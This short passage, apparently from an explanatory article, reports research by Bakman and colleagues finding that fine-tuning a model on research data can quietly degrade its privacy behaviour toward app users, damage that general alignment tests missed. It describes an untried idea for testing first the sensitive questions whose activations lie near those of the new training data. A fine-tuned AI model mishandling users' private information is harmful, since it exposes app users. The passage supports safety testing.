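For privacy, the hardest part is choosing what to test. General alignment tests missed the damage that Bakman and colleagues found, and a developer who fine-tunes a model on research data might not think to ask it about app users. Bakman and colleagues' explanation suggests that a developer could look, before fine-tuning, for sensitive questions whose activations lie close to those of the new training data, and test those questions first. They didn't try this, and they leave open the problem of how to find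 vulnerable settings in advance.
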